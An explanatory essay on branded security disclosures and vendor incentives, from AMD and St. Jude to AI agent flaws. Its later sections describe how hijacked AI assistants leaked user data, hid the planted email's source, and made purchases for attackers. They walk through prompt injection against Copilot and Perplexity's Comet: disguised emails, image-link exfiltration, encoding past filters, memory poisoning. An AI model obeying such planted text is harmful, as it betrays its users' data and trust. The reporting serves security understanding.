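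The flaws were real. Dan Guido, head of the security firm Trail of Bits, had reviewed the findings before publication at CTS Labs' request, and said publicly that the bugs existed and the attack code worked. His firm had charged for the review, so he was not fully independent, but AMD also acknowledged the flaws about a week after the announcement and promised updates. The research may also have started for ordinary technical reasons. In *Response to the amdflaws publication*, Luk-Zilberman, CTS Labs' chief technology officer, wrote that the team had begun about a year earlier with chips from another manufacturer, ASMedia. It had found what he called backdoors in them and turned to AMD after learning that AMD had outsourced its chipset to ASMedia.

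The AMD flaws were much less dangerous than the publicity implied. AMD pointed out that an attacker needed administrator access to the computer to exploit any of them. Somebody with that access can already read the files, install programs and watch the user. The flaws mainly helped such an attacker hide, because malicious code inside the processor's security component could escape antivirus software and might survive a reinstallation of the operating system. That would matter to an organisation that spies were targeting, but most users had little reason to worry, and no attack on real victims using these flaws is publicly known.

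Venom also required administrator access, but more attackers could meet that requirement. An attacker could rent a virtual machine, act as its legitimate administrator, and try to reach machines belonging to others. To exploit the AMD flaws, an attacker first needed control of the victim's own computer.

CTS Labs kept the technical details out of its public report, so the short notice did not give attackers a working method. But 24 hours was too short for AMD to check 13 flaws, so on the day of the headlines it could not tell its customers whether the claims were true. Investors and journalists also had no answer from the company when they had to judge the claim that its shares were worth $0.

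### St. Jude's heart devices, 2016

A security researcher with an openly financial motive can still be right about a flaw. MedSec, a medical device security startup, spent 18 months examining the products of four manufacturers. It concluded that pacemakers and other implants made by St. Jude Medical had serious flaws that could let an attacker make a device malfunction or drain its battery. SecurityWeek reported that St. Jude had an email address for such findings and that MedSec did not use it. MedSec instead went to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. Muddy Waters licensed the research, hired MedSec as a consultant and offered to pay it according to how the investment performed.

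The two companies published on 25 August 2016 without notifying St. Jude. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). The company denied the claims and sued both companies for defamation. It also had money at stake, because it had agreed in April to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion.

At first the independent evidence seemed to favour St. Jude, because researchers at the University of Michigan concluded that the report did not prove the flaws existed. In the autumn, the security consultancy Bishop Fox, working for the defendants in the lawsuit, called the security claims "by and large, accurate". NetSec.news' *St. Jude Medical Faces New Allegations of Medical Device Vulnerabilities* reported that the consultants had reproduced four attacks from three metres away. They thought the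 right equipment could extend the range to 100 metres, but had not demonstrated this.

Regulators, who had no stake in the share price, provided better confirmation. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Homeland Security warned of vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home transmitter, which communicates with the implant from the patient's home (Mezher, 2017, *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*). Fortune (2017) wrote that the FDA had no reports of harm to patients and that St. Jude sent out an automatic update. *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* (Cryptography Engineering), by a cryptographer who had worked on the review for the defendants, adds that the FDA later issued a recall for many of the devices.

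The regulators did not endorse everything Muddy Waters had said. The firm had called for a recall and a halt to sales while St. Jude fixed the flaws. During its investigation, the FDA told patients to keep using their devices because the benefits "far outweigh" the security risks. A patient who switched off a home transmitter out of fear might have lost useful medical monitoring to avoid an attack that nobody had carried out.

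MedSec's motive probably affected the timing of its disclosure, though it did not make the findings false. CrowdStrike could wait for patches and still get its publicity. A short seller needs bad news that the market does not yet know, so a quiet repair would have made MedSec's research much less valuable to Muddy Waters. Patients waited more than four months after the public accusation for the January update. MedSec might have argued that St. Jude would have moved even more slowly after a private report, and there is no way to check. MD+DI's *Are St. Jude Medical's Devices Secure?* noted that tying a disclosure to short selling was reportedly unprecedented. Reporters had reason to recall the case eighteen months later, when AMDFlaws appeared.

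### The arguments over naming flaws

The simplest argument for naming vulnerabilities is that people remember words better than numbers, and it applies especially to the people who control budgets. After a serious flaw in the web software Rails in 2013, engineers told Patrick McKenzie for weeks that vice-presidents had blocked the repair because they did not understand how bad the flaw was. He recounted on Kalzumeus that the engineers often could not tell which "Rails bug" a colleague meant. He thought a manager was more likely to postpone an expensive product launch for Heartbleed than for a flaw identified only by a number.

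In *The Real Problem With Naming Vulnerabilities*, Miessler accepts that marketing gets management's attention but finds it troubling that anyone needs it to do something as obviously necessary as patching. He advises installing patches as they arrive rather than waiting for a vulnerability that has its own website. Most organisations can't install every patch promptly, however, so they have to choose which to install first.

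Secunia, a Danish vendor that tracked vulnerabilities, tried to measure the effect of publicity on patching. CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities* reported Secunia's finding that software makers had patched 600 products within 40 days of Heartbleed. A later set of OpenSSL fixes, in August 2014, drew little attention, and after 100 days software makers had patched only 75 of the roughly 200 products that Secunia thought needed them. But The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015) included Secunia's figures for an OpenSSL flaw from June 2014, which got far less publicity than Heartbleed and still led to patches for 800 products. Software makers may still have been alert two months after Heartbleed, or the June flaw may have affected more products. Without knowing how many products needed each fix, it is impossible to say how much the name mattered.

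Cris Thomas of IBM, who dislikes branded flaws, gave Axios evidence that seems to favour them. He said his testers rarely found Heartbleed or most other branded flaws any more, but found "boring old MS08-067 and MS17-010 all the time". These are Microsoft's labels for patches from 2008 and 2017. The flaw patched in 2017 is a poor example of an obscure one, though, because the attack tool EternalBlue used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world. A 2017 scan cited by Red Hat also found more than 200,000 devices still vulnerable to Heartbleed.

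People with no product to sell also name flaws. Grooten's example is DROWN, a weakness in encrypted web connections that academic researchers named. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews several large disclosures by researchers, including one for Trojan Source, a way of hiding malicious changes in program code from the people who check it. Its finders began with 13 affected software makers, and the number grew to 19 once they used CERT/CC's coordination system. A shared name makes it easier for that many organisations to discuss the same problem. But academics also have careers to think about. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use CVE identifiers, which were meant only to label flaws, as a sign of their work's impact.

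The main objection to naming flaws is that the names take attention from worse ones. Red Hat judged that only two of the many branded flaws of 2020 had merited extra explanation for its customers. The company has its own reasons to prefer calm, since it has to answer those customers whenever a frightening name appears, but it also fixed 2,040 vulnerabilities that year and so had plenty to compare the branded ones with. Red Hat also said that the names Spectre and Meltdown, given to processor flaws announced in 2018, made the flaws easier to talk about but hid how complicated they were.

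Repeated scares may also teach people to ignore warnings, a worry Kerner raised after Venom. By 2020 some experts mocked any flaw with a name, and Cimpanu wrote in *CERT/CC launches Twitter bot to give security bugs random names* that people had played down some major bugs just because they had one. So a vendor that brands a minor flaw can make it harder for the next person who finds a serious one to get attention for it.

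Christopher Dawson, who edited a blog for the security vendor Fortinet, said "Developers don't want logos. Marketing wants logos," and suggested adopting medicine's approach to naming. In May 2015, days before Venom was announced, the World Health Organization had published guidelines that advised against disease names that cause "undue fear". The Christian Science Monitor recalled that Egypt had ordered the slaughter of 300,000 pigs in 2009 to stop swine flu, although people were mostly catching it from each other. Under similar rules, Venom might have been called VEV, for "virtualization escape vulnerability". But the security industry has no body with the WHO's authority, and security vendors, unlike hospitals, can win customers by discovering a frightening threat.

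### CERT/CC's random names

CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether branded flaws are good for security. The answer alludes to a Taoist parable in which a farmer replies "Maybe" each time his neighbours call his luck good or bad, because the next event may reverse their verdict. CERT/CC also advises companies whose flaws are getting more attention than they deserve to publish a clear and accurate account of the facts, so that users and reporters can judge how worried to be.

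In October 2020, CERT/CC researcher Leigh Metcalf introduced Vulnonym, a Twitter bot that gave each new CVE identifier a neutral adjective-noun name, such as "Arbitrary Albatross". Metcalf compared the idea to internet domain names, which spare people from remembering numerical addresses. The goal was a name people could remember "without implying how scary (or not scary)" the flaw was.

SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities* explains the method. CERT/CC took lists of words from Wiktionary and used a piece of mathematics called the Cantor depairing function to choose from them. The ordinary Cantor pairing function combines two whole numbers, x and y, into a single number:

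n = (x + y)(x + y + 1)/2 + y

No two pairs give the same n, so the calculation also works in reverse. If n is 7, x must be 2 and y must be 1. Vulnonym split a number from the CVE identifier into two numbers this way, then used one to pick the adjective and the other the noun. Each identifier therefore led to its own pair of words, and nobody's opinion of the flaw affected the choice. If someone found a word offensive, CERT/CC could remove it from the list and generate a new name.

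Vulnonym's neutral selection process did not always produce neutral names. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* reported that the first one its author saw was "Terrible Meteor". "Filthy Python" referred to a flaw in video-conferencing software, not the Python programming language. A high-risk flaw in Chrome for Android was named "Brisk Squirt", which might have been awkward to say in a board meeting. The words had no connection with the product or the problem, so they didn't help people recall which flaw a name meant, whereas "Heartbleed" at least hinted at a data leak in the Heartbeat feature.

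Vulnonym could not stop vendors from choosing their own names for flaws, and SecurityWeek doubted that they would give up the marketing value of a dramatic one. CERT/CC's aims were not entirely clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* described Vulnonym as an attempt to create the standard name for every flaw. But according to Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020), Metcalf said that she fully expected researchers to keep naming their discoveries and that Vulnonym was not meant to replace those names. Vulnonym was an experiment, and CERT/CC asked users whether they found it useful.

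The names did not catch on. A year later, when researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component in a huge number of programs, people called it Log4Shell. Vendors also kept naming flaws in AI agents, including EchoLeak in 2025.

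## EchoLeak, 2025: a Copilot flaw and the company that found it

In June 2025 Aim Security, an Israeli startup that sold protection to companies using AI, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, can read the emails, files and chats that its user can. A larger security vendor bought Aim twelve weeks after the disclosure, compared with a year between Heartbleed and the purchase of Codenomicon.

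### How one email could leak a company's files

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, documents and chats for relevant passages and passes them to a language model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because the mailbox contains emails from strangers, an outsider with no access to Copilot could send an email containing instructions that the model might follow, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

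Itay Ravia, Aim's head of research, explained the method in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Microsoft screened incoming text for instructions aimed at an AI. Aim's email got through because it read like instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. It was also long and covered many subjects that employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence. When the recipient asked Copilot about one of them, Copilot was likely to retrieve the email along with documents from the recipient's company.

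The email told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker. A web server's owner can see which addresses visitors request, so a single request to that address would give the attacker the information. Microsoft tried to prevent this by removing external links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.

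At this point the employee still had to click the link. Aim removed that step by using an image, which browsers load automatically. Copilot's page allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other addresses on request, and it would have carried the data to the attacker. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, notes that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

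EchoLeak was "zero-click" in that the victim did not have to open the email or click anything, but the victim did have to use Copilot. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explained that the attack began when the victim asked about a subject mentioned in the email. This was not much of an obstacle, because people who pay for an assistant ask it questions. Still, an attacker could not choose the moment, and an employee who never used Copilot was safe. Readers of Fortune could easily have missed this, because Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot scans emails in the background and follows the instructions it finds there.

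### From January to June

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, after examining Copilot for about three months. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

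Gruss called Microsoft's five-month response time "on the (very) high side". He said this was partly because the problem was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Under Project Zero's 90-day rule, the details would have come out in April, while the first fix was still incomplete. Aim chose to wait instead, giving Microsoft as much notice as it needed. Gruss hoped publication would get other companies with similar products to "wake up".

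Aim gave the story to Fortune in advance. Goldman's article appeared at 8 a.m. New York time, and the CVE entry followed about 80 minutes later, according to the timestamp in GCVE's record (2025). The entry, CVE-2025-32711, is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and has a one-sentence description, so anyone who wanted to understand the flaw had to read Aim's account or press coverage of it.

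Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because the company counted effects beyond the flawed component and some ability to alter data, and the database counted neither. Platform companies usually prefer low ratings, so Microsoft's higher score is odd. It may have done the company little harm, because Microsoft could announce the problem and the fix together.

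Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak in the wild. Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had let it fix the flaw before customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Outsiders cannot check this very well, because the attack left almost nothing for a victim to notice and Microsoft holds the server logs. But nobody has identified a victim since.

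Four months later, Microsoft published a flaw with the same official title as EchoLeak, the same score of 9.3 and the same rating on every component of that score, but no brand name (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). The official descriptions are too short to show whether the two were equally dangerous in practice. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. STAR Labs gives a figure of about 0.5% for the October flaw, which is lower than for most flaws. GCVE's figure for EchoLeak was about 7% in November 2026, higher than for 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had repaired it eighteen months earlier. The two figures may come from different dates, but 7% makes little sense as a forecast for a flaw that no longer exists. It may partly reflect how much people had written about EchoLeak.

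### The claim to be first

Ravia called EchoLeak "the first known zero-click AI vulnerability" in the opening summary of his post. In the questions and answers at the end, he made a narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw in a widely used generative AI product to depend mainly on an AI weakness, require no specific user behaviour, and put no limits on which data an attacker could take. He acknowledged that earlier attacks had also stolen data, but said they either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious document or could take very little.

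Most of the press used the broad version. Goldman described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, and TechSpot used the same phrase in its headline, *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) came out the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* opened with "In a world first". Readers could also take the word "attack" to mean that criminals had attacked somebody, when Aim had run a demonstration.

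Gruss's quotes were more frightening than the technical post. He told Fortune that he "would be terrified" if he were introducing agents at a company, and that every Fortune 500 company he knew was terrified too. Fortune also used the quoted phrase in its headline. The same article mentioned that Aim was offering interim protection to clients whose other agents might have the flaw. Ravia's post told worried readers that Aim had developed guardrails that could protect "all AI agents and RAG applications", but gave no test results for them. He had just explained that Microsoft's filter failed because a malicious email can look like an ordinary one, and Aim's guardrails would have faced the same problem.

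But along with the alarm, Gruss gave Fortune's readers an accurate explanation of the underlying problem. He compared agents to a person who does everything he reads, and he thought a lasting solution would require a new design that separates instructions from data.

Aim also introduced the term "LLM scope violation" (LLM is short for large language model). Ravia defined it as a case in which an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He accepted that EchoLeak was best classed as indirect prompt injection but argued that defenders needed finer categories. He compared this with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. Once overflows in the stack, one part of memory, had their own name, people could develop a defence specifically for them.

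That is a reasonable argument for a term that describes something a defence can detect. An outside email that asks for information from elsewhere in the mailbox is suspicious, and a filter could search for such requests. But nearly every prompt injection that steals private data fits the definition, so it is unclear what the term distinguishes. The term was also convenient for Aim, because Ravia wrote that existing public guardrails did not stop scope violations and that Aim's did. Some reporters treated the term as a technical discovery. TechSpot, for example, called it a novel technique that manipulates "the internal logic of large language models".

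### What was new about it

The software developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, disagreed on the day of publication. In a post with the same title as Aim's, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), he called the attack an extended variant of something people had already seen "in a dozen different products". He did not think the pattern was new or needed its own term, because it had the same cause as every earlier prompt injection.

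Willison has a name of his own for the dangerous combination, which he set out five days later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An attacker may be able to steal data from any agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker can control
- a way to send information out

In EchoLeak, Copilot had access to private data because it searched the employee's files, and it was exposed to untrusted content because anyone could email the employee. It could also send data out, because loading an image sent a request that could carry the data to an attacker's server.

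Other researchers had already stolen data from the same product. Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January and February 2024, a year before Aim did. His own account, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, describes a malicious email that took control of the assistant and made it call its tools without human involvement. In August 2024, Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* reported that Copilot would search for more emails and documents without the user's consent. Rehberger then hid the data in invisible characters within a link, which the victim had to click. Michael Bargury demonstrated another attack at the DEF CON hacking conference the same month. Willison (2024), in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, described a video in which Copilot leaked data after a user asked it to summarise an email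 containing hidden text.

Aim's attack improved on these. Bargury's victim had to direct Copilot to the malicious email, and Rehberger's had to click a link, whereas Aim's only had to ask Copilot about a common subject. That difference matters a great deal to an attacker, since each step that depends on the victim makes an attack more likely to fail. Aim also got past four separate protections in one chain. So Ravia's narrow claim may well be correct, and Willison did not dispute it. He objected, rightly, to presenting the pattern as new. A reader who saw only "world first" would not have learned that people had warned Microsoft about malicious emails to Copilot for over a year.

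Reddy and Gujral's study gives Aim less academic support than it may appear to. The two George Washington University researchers published it in the proceedings of an AI association's symposium in November 2025, and its full title calls EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. They wrote that prompt injection had been "largely considered theoretical" before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches. But EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either, and they say that disclosure prevented any harm.

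They also state that they relied entirely on public information and neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments. Yet they refer to results "in our tests" when discussing a table of defences that they label theoretical in its caption. They cite Aim at almost every step of their account of the attack, and they did not search earlier cases to check whether it was the first. The study gives sensible practical advice, such as keeping outside emails separate from internal documents unless the user asks for both. On whether the attack was new, however, it mostly repeats Aim's claim in an academic paper.

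### The sale of Aim

EchoLeak did not help Aim Security raise money from investors. Aim announced its last funding round, of $18 million, four months after it began operating publicly, bringing its total to $28 million with an earlier $10 million. Converge Digest's *Aim raises $18 million for AI enterprise security* (2024) covered the round on 17 June 2024, about seven months before Aim reported the flaw. Lennon's *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security* wrongly dated the round to June 2025, which would make it look as if investors had responded to EchoLeak within weeks. SecurityWeek, which published Lennon's article, had reported the round correctly at the time in *Aim Security Raises $18M to Secure Customers’ Implementation of AI Apps*.

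Aim was sold after the disclosure. Cato Networks (2025), which provides networking and security as a cloud service, announced the purchase on 3 September 2025. The companies did not disclose the price. Calcalist's *Cyber unicorn Cato acquires Aim Security for $350 million* estimated it at $300 million to $350 million in cash and shares. Scheer, reporting for Reuters, put it at about $350 million, citing people close to the deal, and Globes' *Cato Networks buys Israeli GenAI co Aim Security* quoted an estimate of $375 million from the data company PitchBook. Aim had about 30 employees, and even the lowest estimate is more than ten times what investors had put in.

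Cato's announcement credited Aim's researchers with uncovering "the first reported CVE of a zero-click AI vulnerability" in Copilot, and Lennon's article repeated the description almost word for word. Cato evidently thought EchoLeak was worth mentioning to customers and investors. It is harder to say how much it paid for it, because buyers were paying similar amounts for similar companies. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by a firm that advises businesses on technology, listed eight such purchases over 18 months in the autumn of 2025:

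| Company bought | Buyer | Price in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 650 |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | about 500 |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | 300–350 |
| Lakera | Check Point | about 300 |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | 260 |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | about 250 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 180 |
| Apex Security | Tenable | about 105 |

Aim's price was the third highest, but not far above the middle of the range, around $280 million. Forrester thought the buyers wanted skilled staff, a product they could sell soon and early signs of interest from large customers. Above all, they did not want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer on AI security. Sellers had reasons to accept because customers' budgets were tight and small companies struggled to meet different countries' rules.

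Check Point's purchase of Lakera is the most useful comparison. According to Calcalist's sources, Check Point and Akamai both tried to buy Aim, but Cato outbid them. Check Point then paid about $300 million, roughly the price of Aim, for Lakera, which had not found EchoLeak. Lakera had its own products and customers, so this does not show that EchoLeak added nothing to Aim's price. The publicity may have attracted the competing bidders or made Cato willing to pay more. Separating its effect would require the sales figures of all eight companies and some idea of when talks with Cato began, and these are private.

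The market may explain why startups like Aim would work so hard to stand out with a disclosure. Several young companies were selling similar protection to buyers with little experience judging it, and Calcalist reported that one of them, Noma, had just raised $100 million to stay independent.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Varonis, an American data security vendor, published three more named Copilot flaws in 2026. Each attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a prompt. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot carried out the prompt as though the victim had typed it.

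Reprompt came first, in January, and affected the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explained that Copilot's protection against leaks covered only its initial web request, so an attacker could get the data by having Copilot repeat the request. The attacker's server could then send new instructions based on each answer, even after the victim had closed the chat. Varonis had reported the flaw in August 2025 and published its findings when Microsoft fixed it. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) identifies the hackers as Varonis researchers in its second paragraph, although its title sounds like a report of a crime.

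SearchLeak followed in June and affected the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can reach company files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a way of extracting data that closely resembles EchoLeak's. Copilot put the stolen information into the address of a picture, and the browser requested the picture before Microsoft's safeguard had finished processing the answer. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of approved sites and would fetch pictures from other sites. Aim had used Teams for the same purpose a year earlier. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reported that Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" although its CVSS score was 6.5, a medium rating that reflects that the victim had to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

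Varonis published *CoSnitch* in August 2026, eight months after it reported that flaw. The researchers had asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and its answer included an undocumented setting that made this possible. Varonis called the method "meta-hacking". The researchers also found that a web page with hidden text could make Copilot save an attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, where they remained even after the victim changed passwords.

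Varonis gave different accounts of how these flaws were related. In January it described Reprompt as "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because the victim did not have to type anything into Copilot. In June it called SearchLeak a similar attack chain to Reprompt, and in August it wrote that all three of its discoveries shared the same pattern. Each description is defensible. Hiding a prompt in a link differs from planting one in an email that Copilot happens to retrieve, and Microsoft had to repair different software each time. But a company announcing its first Copilot flaw gains from stressing how it differs from a competitor's, and by its third it can present its findings as a body of research. All three posts ended by offering readers a product demonstration.

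As with the Rails bugs that engineers kept confusing, separate names help the people who handle repairs, since EchoLeak and the October flaw have the same official title. To everyone else, a series of names can suggest unrelated accidents, each over by the time the public hears of it. Such a series can also inflate the apparent harm. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, includes AI-generated text that describes SearchLeak as "directly causing harm", though there are no known victims. CoSnitch has its own entry, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (OECD, 2026). Someone counting entries would mainly learn how often vendors published, rather than how often criminals attacked.

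Some reporters did make the connection. The Next Web treated EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as one pattern, in which prompt injection makes old and well-understood web flaws dangerous again. It also wrote, incorrectly, that the three disclosures had come within six months, though EchoLeak was a year older than SearchLeak. Pew surveyed the public about Heartbleed, but nobody seems to have done the same for any of these flaws, so there is no direct evidence of what people learned. Readers who followed the coverage closely could have seen the common weakness by June 2026, but not from the brand names, since none of the four refers to it.

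Willison's "lethal trifecta" is also a catchy name, but it describes the weakness instead of one example. His website has *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison), which cover products from many companies. Customers can apply the term before anyone has found a flaw, by asking whether an assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files also needs a way to send information out. It would not have warned them about everything Varonis found, because the attack on Copilot's memory could plant false instructions without sending any data to the attacker.

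## Perplexity's Comet browser, 2025 and 2026: rivals and vendors report on one product

In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Brave, which makes a competing browser, and several companies that sell security or safety products and services published findings about Comet's flaws. Perplexity worked with some of them on fixes and accused another of "fake security research".

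Comet's assistant can read the page on the screen, open other pages, click, type and fill in forms. An ordinary browser also displays pages written by strangers, but its same-origin policy stops a page on one site from reading the email open in another tab. The policy offers little protection against a hijacked agent, because the agent can open the mailbox with the user's logins and carry what it finds to another site. Opening a web address is enough to send data out, so a browser agent tends to have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

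Perplexity knew of the danger before the launch, because it had hired Trail of Bits, the firm that checked the AMD flaws for CTS Labs. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests from April 2025. When a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. The pages used disguises such as security checks or messages from the user. One attack worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled several words, and the assistant detected the fraud when they corrected the spelling.

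Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said Trail of Bits had helped to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits published its account with Perplexity's endorsement ten months after the tests, when the public had already heard about the problem from one of Perplexity's competitors.

### Brave finds the first fix incomplete

Brave was building an agent for its own browser and examined Comet for comparison. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion. Instructions hidden in one comment led Comet to look up the user's email address, fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post both as a reply on Reddit. Anyone reading the reply could have taken over the user's Perplexity account. The attack was similar to what Trail of Bits had shown in April, so fixing the gaps found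 in the audit had evidently not fully prevented this kind of attack.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, and Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its post on 20 August, 26 days after its report. Brave then added to the post that further tests had shown Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Perplexity said publicly that it had fixed the vulnerability, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both statements could be true if Perplexity meant the exact attack in the demonstration and Brave meant close variants of it.

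Brave gains if people distrust Comet, and its post mentions its own "nearly 100 million users". But some of its claims do not help it sell a browser agent. In October 2025 it showed that Comet could also take instructions from text in a screenshot that was too faint for people to see. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes Brave's conclusion that prompt injection is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers", a category Brave was about to join. Willison found it unclear whether the newer flaws had been fixed.

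Sahib later gave Brave's view of its own influence in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, writing that the company's work had "shaped the conversation in 2025" and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

### Guardio's scams

Guardio, which iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes as a consumer-oriented security vendor, published tests of Comet on the same day as Brave. It called the problem "Scamlexity". Guardio's *Scamlexity* covers three scenarios:

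- Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase.
- Guardio sent an email that claimed to come from an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link and helped the user to fill in the login form.
- A fake medical message led to a page with hidden text, which persuaded Comet to click a button and download a file. The file was harmless.

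Comet bought the watch in some runs, but in others it refused or asked the user to complete the purchase. Guardio did not say how many runs ended each way, so readers could not tell how common the failure was. Guardio also did not test people on the same pages. Google's Safe Browsing list had not flagged the phishing page, so someone using an ordinary browser would have reached it without a warning too. Guardio argued more convincingly that when an agent opens the message and follows the link, its user never sees the odd sender address that might have revealed the scam.

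Nobody lost money in these tests, but AI-generated text in the OECD's *PromptFix Attacks Expose Critical Vulnerabilities in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes the unauthorised purchases as "direct harm to users". The entry is in the same incident monitor that later listed SearchLeak.

### CometJacking

LayerX sells an extension that companies use to control what employees do in their browsers. On 23 July 2025, it announced that it was the first enterprise browser security vendor to support Comet, and said Comet brought "an entirely new class of risks" (LayerX, 2025). Five weeks later, LayerX reported one of those risks to Perplexity.

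The attack that LayerX named CometJacking put its instructions in a link. When the user clicked it, Comet treated the text in the web address as the user's own request, as Copilot did a few months later in Varonis' Reprompt attack. In LayerX's demonstration, Comet collected information from the user's email and calendar and sent it to the researchers. Perplexity had a filter to stop sensitive data from leaving, but a simple encoding got the data past it.

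LayerX sent Perplexity its findings on 27 August. LayerX says Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Perplexity gave TIME a different account, saying that LayerX had worded the report poorly and had not answered requests for clarification (Perrigo, 2025, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*). Perplexity also said it "later identified the issue independently and patched it", and that nobody had exploited it.

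This reply shows that the flaw was real, since Perplexity would not have needed to patch something with no security impact. Only the two companies have the correspondence, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault for the rejection. ActiveFence, which sells safety tools for online platforms and AI systems, also reported a flaw to Perplexity. Its *Perplexing* (2025) says that Perplexity reassessed this flaw after the initial disclosure and gave it a higher classification.

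Both reports became public within about a week of Perplexity making Comet free. Comet had required a paid subscription until then, which meant far fewer people were exposed when Brave and Guardio published their findings in August. The later timing suited the vendors, but it also warned people who were deciding whether to install the browser.

### SquareX and the hidden interface

SquareX also sells a browser security extension. On 19 November 2025 it announced that Comet contained a hidden interface through which the browser could run any command on the user's computer. The interface used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Ordinary browsers are designed to prevent this kind of access so that a malicious web page cannot install software or read files.

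Comet came with two built-in extensions that did not appear in its list of extensions and that users could not turn off. One of them, the Agentic extension, could use the interface. It accepted messages only from Perplexity's own web pages, so a random website could not simply send it a command. An attacker first had to do one of the following:

- find a flaw in Perplexity's website that let the attacker run code in its pages
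- interfere with the connection between the user and Perplexity
- compromise Perplexity itself, for example through an employee
- get a malicious extension onto the user's computer

SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* demonstrates the last of these with a fake extension that impersonated Comet's other built-in extension, passed a command through a Perplexity page and started ransomware. The researchers installed the fake by hand after switching on developer mode, which allows extensions from outside the official store.

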